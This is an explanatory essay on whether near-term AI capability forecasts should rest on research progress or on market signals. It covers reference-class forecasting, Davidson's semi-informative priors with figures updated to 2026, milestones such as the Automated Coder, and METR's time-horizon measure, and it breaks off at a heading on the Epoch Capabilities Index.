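# Research progress or product and market signals as the basis for near-term AI capability forecasts

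## The two reference classes and what they are asked to forecast

A forecast of near-term AI capability is an estimate of when, within about the next five years, AI systems will reach a stated level of performance. No theory of AI yields such dates, so forecasters extend some record of the past. A forecast has a *research anchor* if they extend the record of how often scientists reach hard goals and how fast the best AI models improve on tests. It has a *market anchor* if they extend the record of product releases, revenue, adoption by firms, investment and asset prices. Forecasters disagree about which record deserves more weight, and their answers affect when they expect, for example, AI to take over programming or people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can.

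### The outside view

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations for forecasting from a chosen set of past cases, in their work on the psychology of planning. In Walker's podcast interview *Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman recalled a project at the Hebrew University, about fifty years earlier, to write a high-school textbook. He had asked each member of the team to write down independently when they would hand a finished text to the ministry of education. The answers ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven years or more. He also rated the present team slightly below average. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the team carried on and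 finished eight years later, and that hardly anyone used the textbook.

The team's first estimates came from an *inside view*, based on this textbook, its authors and the chapters still to write. The expert's answer about other teams took the *outside view*, which sets those details aside and starts from the record of a *reference class*, the past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. The frequency of an outcome within the class is its *base rate*, and the base rate of giving up here was 40 percent.

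Flyvbjerg applied the idea to the costs of railways and roads. In his procedure, the forecaster picks a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the present case, works out how outcomes in that class were distributed, and then places the present case in that distribution. He argues that the method helps because planners tend to be optimistic and sometimes deliberately shade their figures to win approval and funds. Using the record of completed projects avoids both problems. A company that forecasts its own AI products while raising money has reason to be optimistic or to shade its figures.

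Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems may well apply to advanced AI. Kahneman told Walker that forecasting the development of AI made very little sense, though he allowed that people can extrapolate for certain kinds of problem where progress is fairly sure.

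### One event, many classes

Even with good records, the forecaster must decide which of them apply. In one of Kahneman's examples, a new film can be grouped with its director's earlier films or with other films of its genre, and the two groups may have sold very differently. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

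Many philosophers had treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the doctrine that a probability is a frequency in some series of cases. Hájek argues that the rival interpretations face versions of it too, including subjectivism, which holds that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster who calls a number "just my own credence" still faces the problem, because the number depends on some choice about which resemblances matter.

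The arrival of an AI that can do all the programming at a software company would be the achievement of an ambitious scientific goal, another step on a rising curve of test scores, the automation of an occupation, and a new product from a fast-growing industry. Each description suggests a different set of past cases to forecast from, and the event alone does not determine which set is right.

According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. This favors short-range AI forecasting over long-range forecasting, because someone who predicts scores on dozens of tests can build a record of correct and incorrect predictions, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single event without precedent. For hard cases, Kahneman advised using more than one reference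 class. If the results agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they conflict, the forecaster needs to think further.

People also use the term "outside view" for several different methods. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, listed those he had heard described that way. Besides reference classes, they included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He objected that people were giving the other techniques the credibility of Kahneman's method without justification, and he recommended dropping the phrase. Some readers thought this went too far. One of them still found it useful to call reasoning from patterns the outside view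 and reasoning about mechanisms the inside view.

The objection is fair, but Kokotajlo's warning applies with some force to AI forecasts. Counting how often scientists reach hard goals is reference class forecasting in the strict sense, and it can mislead if the class includes the wrong cases. Extending a line through past test scores is trend extrapolation, which uses one series instead of many completed cases and can mislead if the trend changes direction. Calling research and markets two "reference classes" is therefore slightly loose, since each supplies both classes and trends.

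### Milestones

A forecast needs a target that observers can recognise. A *capability milestone* is a stated level of performance that an AI system either has or has not reached. The simplest kind is a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), such as 90 percent on a named test by a named date. Anyone with access to the system and the test can check whether it reached that score, but the result doesn't establish how well the system does useful work.

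Other milestones use measures broader than a single test. The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, so forecasters can compare models and follow progress without relying on any one test. A milestone on either scale is a threshold, such as a time horizon of one working month.

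The *Automated Coder* is a different kind of milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defined it as an AI that can fully automate the coding work of a project aiming at AGI, replacing its entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined it as AI that such a company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. The newer wording captures what people care about, which is whether the AI matters more than the staff. But a company might never have to make that choice, so outsiders would have to use what they could learn about its work to infer whether it had reached the milestone.

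The wording of a question can change a forecast more than evidence does. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how AGI was defined.

To forecast a milestone defined in other terms, a forecaster also has to estimate what level of the measure corresponds to it. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that they do not know which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They also have to guess how much revenue an AI company would have by the time it reached that milestone. Two people can therefore agree on the whole of a trend and still disagree about the date because they place the threshold differently.

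### Capability, deployment and effect

Forecasters who disagree about dates are sometimes forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. *Capability existence* comes when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows, before broad social effects appear. The *onset of societal transformation* comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Language models drafted most of the report's text under the researchers' direction, so its classification is more useful here than its historical facts.

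Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The length of the gaps between stages is an open question. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a developer from releasing a finished system, while a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own adoption.

The Automated Coder belongs to the first stage, even though its definition mentions layoffs, because it could exist in one company while programmers everywhere else kept their jobs. Market evidence mostly comes from deployment and after, so using it to date a capability requires reasoning backwards. If customers go on paying for work that an AI does well, the capability exists and has existed for some time. A lack of paying customers is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since the price may be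 too high or the firm may not have reorganised the work yet.

### The case for each anchor

Supporters of the research anchor can argue that developers train and test a model before they sell it, so research measurements can show a change before sales figures do and can cover systems that no customer has used. Sales also change for reasons unrelated to capability. Kokotajlo et al.'s *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions the share of computing power that companies devote to serving users and the profit margins they earn on it. In 2025, the AI Futures Project had already said it preferred capability data because revenue trends change all the time and it wanted to predict what drives those changes.

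The argument for the market anchor starts with the weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers know what the popular ones contain, can train models towards them, and can choose which results to publicise. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A customer who renews a subscription has tried the system on real work and found it worth the money, and such renewals are expensive to fake on a large scale. The usual measure of this spending is the *run rate*, or annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less over the past year.

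Each argument seems sound to me for a different question. Early evidence is a large advantage for forecasting whether a capability will exist in a laboratory. It matters much less for forecasting whether a system can handle ordinary work, where payment is stronger evidence than a score. Investment and share prices are weaker market evidence than customers' spending because they reflect investors' expectations rather than actual use.

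### Two forms of each anchor

Either anchor can give early or late dates, because each comes in two forms.

The research anchor can mean the rate of rare discoveries. The forecaster asks how often scientists have reached comparably ambitious goals, as Tom Davidson did for transformative AI with four reference classes, and converts the answer into a yearly probability. This probability is usually small, so these forecasts tend to give late dates. At a hypothetical 2 percent a year, for example, the probability of success within five years is just under 10 percent, and it takes about 34 years to reach 50 percent.

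The research anchor can also mean the trend in measured capability. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. If the forecaster sets a finite threshold and the doubling continues, a milestone that looks remote today can fall within the near term. Forecasts based on this trend tend to give early dates, and the main risks are that growth slows or that the measure stops tracking useful work.

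Market evidence divides in much the same way. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue growth usually gives early dates, for the same reason that extrapolating test trends does. One simple calculation by the AI Futures Project has revenue reaching $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, though the group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use by firms and people, usually points to late dates, because firms have to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Slow diffusion is good evidence about when AI will change the economy, but much poorer evidence about when a capability will first exist, because these steps take time even when the technology already works.

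The choice between research and market signals thus does little to determine the forecast date. Kokotajlo reported in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he had reached nearly the same date for the Automated Coder using time horizons, revenue or the speed-up that AI gives programmers. He took this as some reason for more confidence, although he and his co-authors acknowledge that a subconscious bias towards their existing views may have influenced their choice of inputs. A forecaster who switches from test scores to revenue growth may hardly change the date, while one who stays with research but counts discoveries instead of extrapolating test scores may move it decades later.

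## Forecasting from how often hard research goals are reached

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), forecasts AGI from how often researchers reach hard goals. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation they used, and whether they have built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson's central estimate was that this person should give AGI about an 8 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

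His definition of AGI also required the software to cost no more than a human doing the same work. He called the answer a prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence, and he expected readers to adjust it using that evidence.

### From Laplace's rule to a yearly chance

Davidson started from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Three sunrises in three days would not justify certainty, even though the share of sunrises is 100 percent. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of this probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary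 failure to the record and then taking the share of successes.

If each year of research counts as one attempt at AGI, the years from 1956 to 2020 contain 65 failed attempts. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/67 chance of AGI in 2021 and a chance of about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected the 20 percent figure for 2036 as too high because the rule makes success implausibly likely at the start of a project. The rule assumes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so someone at the Dartmouth conference who followed it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Those odds are unrealistic given how long ambitious research projects take. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83 percent if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month.

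He therefore kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds, based on how hard the goal looked before anyone tried. The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance for the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. The other two inputs are the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial.

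With one virtual success the mathematics is short. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + n), so the chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The chance of failure in the trial after that is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying k of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1) as the chance of k more failures. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is therefore

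k / (N + n + k − 1).

Davidson's central choice was N = 300. After 65 years without success, the formula gives a 16/380, or 4.2 percent, chance of success in the next sixteen years. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/82, or 19.5 percent.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after N − 1 trials. Davidson's 1/300 therefore implies that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within 299 years. The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the resulting forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise clear explanation of the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is his probability of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would have produced a probability of about 15 percent by 2036.

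Two of the inputs matter little when the first-trial probability is this low, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. Halving the virtual successes lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises it to 4.8 percent. Davidson also tried starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. After he gave less weight to years in which technology advanced slowly, the result was still about 3 percent.

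### Choosing the past cases

The first-trial probability has to come from somewhere, and Davidson took it from four reference classes.

| Past cases | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
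| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten are in progress, but he expected less than half of one to arrive per decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history, with more weight on periods of fast progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Time from statement to resolution | About 1/170 | Least |

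From these Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 a year. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The class he trusted most is flawed because it lists successful fields and leaves out the ones that failed. His cautious reading tries to correct for this by putting the chance of success within a century at 25 percent. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Ancient ambitions would give a much lower number, and nothing in the method rules them out. This is the reference class problem again, and he handled it much as Kahneman advised, by using several classes and seeing where they overlapped.

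The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class he found least relevant. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts had collected from Wikipedia, with the dates on which mathematicians proposed and resolved them. Many were still open, so averaging only the resolved ones would have made conjectures look easier than they are. She used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that also counts the years an open conjecture has already lasted. The share of conjectures still open fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6 percent (1/170) chance of being resolved in a given year, and about a 3 percent chance over five years.

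Bergal listed several biases, including that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that unusually hard ones may be more famous. An exponential curve fits the data well, and such a curve has the same yearly chance of a solution throughout. If some conjectures were far harder than others, the easy ones would be solved early and the yearly chance would drop with age. Taken at face value, the fit suggests that a long record of failure is little evidence about the next year. This would barely change Davidson's forecast, since raising the virtual successes to ten, which has nearly the same effect, only moves it from 4.2 percent to 5.1 percent.

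These data describe mathematics done by people, but AI models have begun to contribute too. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. In July Fortune (2026) reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician named Alpöge had found with a language model. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can always be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In Alpöge's example the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI credited a model named Astra with ten more advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens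 of Erdős's problems, said such models were dramatically changing mathematical research.

Calculating a new base rate would require knowing how many problems the models attempted. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Terence Tao warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." The later results are more impressive than those he was discussing, but his point about counting still holds. The half-life of 117 years may well be out of date, and no one has published the data needed to replace it. For AGI forecasts, it matters more that a rate of discovery can jump when researchers get a new kind of tool, which could also happen in AI research.

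### The forecast at the end of 2026

If AGI does not arrive before the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failures to enter into Davidson's formula. At N = 300, the formula then gives a 10/380, or 2.6 percent, chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and a 5/375, or 1.3 percent, chance by the end of 2031.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2031, from the end of 2026 |
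|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The forecast for 2036 falls almost entirely because the window is shorter. The yearly chance at N = 300 has hardly moved, from 1/365 to 1/371. In the same six years AI went from GPT-3, a model that mostly continued text, to systems that write software and settle open conjectures. This progress doesn't affect the calculation, which counts only whether AGI exists. The expected date also moves later, because each year without AGI adds a year to the remaining wait. At N = 300, the wait for a 50 percent chance was 299 years in 1956 and will be 370 years at the end of 2026.

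This is a good reason to distrust the calendar-year version as a forecast for 2026, even if it was a sensible starting point in 1956. Anyone who sees how much AI has improved and still gives AGI a 1.3 percent chance within five years needs a further argument that the improvement is irrelevant.

### Years, researchers or computation

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when a field is growing. Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spanned several orders of magnitude, so going from one million researcher-years to two million seemed about as promising as going from one thousand to two thousand.

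To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that the two versions should agree for a field growing at an ordinary pace. He took that pace to be 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers, his proxy for the number of AI researchers, had risen by about 11 percent a year for two decades, so each calendar year counted as about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials. With roughly 160 failures and 40 future trials, the formula gives 40/499, or 8 percent by 2036, twice the calendar-year figure.

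The third version defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. This required Davidson to decide how much computation to treat as equivalent to a given amount of research. He used an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition 44-fold in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research effort as equal to about five doublings of computation. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation counts as about eleven ordinary years of research.

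Between 1956 and 2020, the computation behind the largest system grew by nearly eighteen factors of ten. Eleven of them came from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending, which he assumed had risen from $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost to train. This total growth amounts to about 190 failed trials. He then assumed that computing would become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. The formula gives a probability of about 7 percent if spending on the largest training run reaches a maximum of $100 million, and 12 or 13 percent if the maximum is $100 billion.

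Davidson averaged these results with three others that use biological estimates. One assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, which he put at 10^24 operations. Another gives equal probability to each factor of ten between 10^21 operations and 10^41, the latter being an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Both are speculative, as he says. Including the biological estimates raised his central figure for the computation version to 15 percent.

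The same skeptical starting point, 1/300 a year, leads to a forecast of 4, 8 or 15 percent depending on what counts as a trial. Davidson considered the first-trial probability the most important input, and varying it across his whole preferred range changes the forecast about sixfold. But replacing his central value with the conjecture rate of 1/170 raises the forecast only from 4.2 to 6.4 percent, while measuring trials in computation instead of years nearly quadruples it. The unit of effort therefore matters about as much as the choice of past cases, though forecasters debate it far less.

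Spending on computation appears to have exceeded Davidson's lower scenario, in which the largest training run costs no more than $100 million until 2036. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin put the AI industry's capital investment for that year at perhaps $600 billion. This figure covers more than training, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, but investment on this scale is still hard to reconcile with a $100 million limit. The trend in the price of computation is less clear. Davidson's hundredfold fall over sixteen years is about 25 percent a year, a little slower than the 30 percent that Wiblin gives for the past decade. In the first half of 2026, however, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half.

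A forecaster in 2020 who foresaw the faster growth in computation would have put the probability above 15 percent, but computation already used without producing AGI now counts as failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run reaches the lower scenario's 2036 level by the end of 2026 and the upper scenario's level by 2036. There would then be about 230 failed trials and 33 still to come, and the chance of AGI in the remaining decade would be about 6 percent. That is half of what the formula gave in 2020 for the same growth, but more than twice the calendar-year figure. Wiblin also expects AI companies to be using so much of the world's chip and memory production by 2030 that they can no longer increase training computation as quickly, which would leave fewer trials.

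Davidson's final estimate gave equal initial weight to years, researchers and computation, and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. The result was an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with 1 percent and 18 percent as deliberately extreme low and high estimates. He also calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. By his definition it had not, so 4.6 percent is the more useful number today.

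### When discoveries become more expensive

Counting trials by research effort would mislead if each unit of effort achieved less over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found effort rising and productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Chip makers now need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to maintain the regular doubling of chip density known as Moore's law.

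*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes an estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so effort has to double in that time to make up for it. It also discusses the economist Benjamin Jones's explanation for the decline, which is that as successful research adds to what is known, new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute.

Progress can stay fast despite these findings if research effort grows quickly enough. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies hired more people. A field with 11 percent more researchers every year doubles its effort in less than seven years, well within the 13 years that the estimate requires. Davidson's use of percentage increases already allows for this, because each new trial takes more researcher-years than the last. Assuming that effort will keep growing is risky, because trials would become rarer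 every year if the number of AI researchers or the supply of chips levelled off.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) points out that Bloom and colleagues' estimates depend on an assumed equation linking research effort to progress, an assumption that neither their paper nor their data supports. A reader who rejects the equation has little reason to trust the precise numbers and could reasonably doubt the main conclusion too.

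Wiblin passes on an anecdote from an AI researcher that fits Bloom and colleagues' account. Some tasks that took this researcher a year as a doctoral student a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code libraries. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet in Wiblin's view it has only kept AI progress roughly constant. One anecdote can't establish how fast problems get harder, but it suggests that faster tools may not lead to faster discovery. This matters for anyone who expects AI's recent success in mathematics or programming to speed up AI research proportionally.

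### The argument from missing discoveries

Davidson deliberately ignored what current AI systems lack. Many people who expect AGI to take a long time base their argument on what is missing. They name an ability that people have and language models don't, argue that bigger models won't acquire it, and conclude that AGI first requires a discovery whose date nobody can predict.

Several well-known researchers and commentators made versions of this argument in 2025. In October Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without supervision, "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stressed continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age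 of research. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that machines will need to learn a model of the world.

The argument is very strong if its premises are right. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI if it needs several separate breakthroughs and a known number of them are still missing. To be generous, he used Laplace's rule, which gives each breakthrough an unrealistically high 50 percent chance in the first year. With one breakthrough missing after 64 years of effort, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. With two it is 4 percent, and with three it is 0.8 percent. Even by 2120, the chance with three missing is only 22 percent. The chances fall this quickly because he multiplied them together, which is correct only if progress on each breakthrough is independent of progress on the others. If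 a single idea could supply both continual learning and a model of the world, the two should count as one breakthrough.

The argument then depends on whether the listed abilities are necessary, which events in the winter of 2025–26 partly tested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and during December, by Wiblin's account, tens of thousands of programmers began to report that they could leave agents alone with substantial projects. Two months after his remark about slop, Karpathy wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." This surprised Wiblin, who had just finished preparing an episode on why forecasts were getting later. As far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning, world models or the other supposed obstacles.

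His explanation is that developers trained better models with more data and computation, and mistakes at each step of a long task became rare enough to make delegation worthwhile. If a task has a hundred steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 37 percent of such tasks. At 99.9 percent, it finishes about 90 percent. A gradual improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability, and a forecaster waiting for a discovery would have missed it.

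The arrival of useful programming agents counts against one version of the argument. Wiblin recalls interviews from 2025 in which people claimed that AI would not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually or had a major design change. These agents came without any visible design change or continual learning, and apparently with less than a hundredfold gain in reliability. Karpathy's remark that agents needed another decade was a poor forecast for programming, the work he knew best.

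The episode provides less evidence about AGI. Karpathy's later comments were about his own profession, and a person can believe that agents have transformed programming and still expect AGI in the 2030s. Wiblin may also have been unable to see some progress on the obstacles, since AI companies do not publish all their methods.

Skeptics can also reply that programming was the easiest place for AI to succeed. A computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce the ones that work. Running a business involves vague goals, and the consequences of a decision may take months to appear. Models given charge of real shops were still losing money in mid-2026. Wiblin himself considers this argument the strongest one for a long wait. He says present training methods may be unable to teach models to generalize to unfamiliar situations,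 learn from few examples, or have original insights.

Wiblin also looked for signs of original insight in OpenAI's unit distance result. The model tried the possible ways of disproving the conjecture one after another and succeeded with a laborious technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and so had not tried very hard to refute it. Wiblin said that a sudden reconceptualization of the problem would have changed his mind more, because developers don't directly train models to do that. But he acknowledged that people also solve most mathematical problems by methodically applying familiar tools. If most research gets done that way, a lack of sudden insights may not be much of an obstacle.

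The main disagreement is about whether training on tasks with checkable answers also makes models better at messy work. If it does, developers may not need to discover new methods. If the effect is weak, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a research programme. Wiblin said he had seen no published evidence that settles the question. Over the first half of 2026, he brought his forecast for fully automated AI research forward by about a year. He thought 2028 plausible but would not rule out the mid-2030s.

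I think the record justifies less confidence in any particular list of obstacles than its proponents showed in 2025, though it would be a mistake to assume that no obstacle is real. A forecaster would want a count of past claims that AI needed some discovery before it could do a task, and the share of those claims that turned out to be right. Without that count, people tend to remember the obstacles that were overcome and forget those that remain.

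### How much a prior can say about the near term

Davidson's method treats research as a series of independent attempts that either produce AGI or achieve nothing. An obvious objection is that researchers build on partial results, so the chance of success should be tiny at first and grow over time. To test this, he modelled AGI as a set of separate goals, each with its own prior, and left open how many of them researchers had already reached. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, so that only its distribution over time would change. At his central setting, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two goals and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. In a model where researchers had to complete the steps in order, the yearly chances were within a factor of two of the original model's after about fifty years.

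The probability goes up because these models move success from the early decades, when it was least likely, to later ones. The complaint is therefore correct about how research works but changes the forecast surprisingly little. This holds only while the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. The table of missing breakthroughs shows how sharply the probability falls for a forecaster who claims to know that three are left, and evidence that only one easy step remained would raise it just as sharply.

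Davidson himself described a limit that is a more serious problem for near-term forecasts. He wrote that the method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come toward a goal and how fast they are moving. His example was the number of transistors on a chip, where extending the trend works better than asking how often engineers achieve great things. Progress toward most near-term AI milestones can be measured in this way. If the best model scores 60 percent on a benchmark and the leading score has been rising by 15 points every six months, the half-life of mathematical conjectures has almost no bearing on next year's result.

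The method also cannot distinguish well between similar goals. Davidson admitted that his judgments about phrases such as "ambitious technology" would probably stay the same if he made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder. An Automated Coder is much easier to build than AGI, since it only has to replace a company's programmers. Any AGI that was fast and cheap enough could do that job too, so an Automated Coder should be at least about as likely as AGI by any given date. The 1.3 percent for the next five years is therefore closer to a lower bound on the probability of an Automated Coder than to an estimate of it.

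In 2021 Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI that a forecaster could perhaps rule out the next five years. Lowering the figures is harder to defend now. Wiblin quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon." The evidence Davidson left out may now be a reason to raise them.

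How far to raise them depends on the strength of that evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase. Starting from Davidson's 4.6 percent, the probability rises to about 33 percent if AI's progress so far is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. To reach 50 percent, the progress has to be about 21 times as likely. Someone who thinks an important discovery is missing will put this ratio much lower, because they think models could go on improving at programming and mathematics for years without getting much closer to AGI. Someone who sees the same progress as steady movement towards AGI will put it higher, and the prior will soon have little effect on their estimate.

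## Extrapolating measured capability

Davidson's formula does not take into account how capable AI has become. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend instead takes a measure of capability, estimates how fast it has been rising, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in finding a measure that keeps the same meaning as models progress from answering short questions to doing days of programming. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two attempts at such a measure.

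### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first times people on tasks from its test. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced the current version, which has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who work as fast as they can. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or uses a researcher's estimate if nobody has completed the task under timed conditions. The professionals know as little about the surrounding project as a new employee would, so someone who works on the same code every day might need much less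 time.

A model then tries each task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the curve falls, and the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only a little over an hour.

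A model may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

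### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

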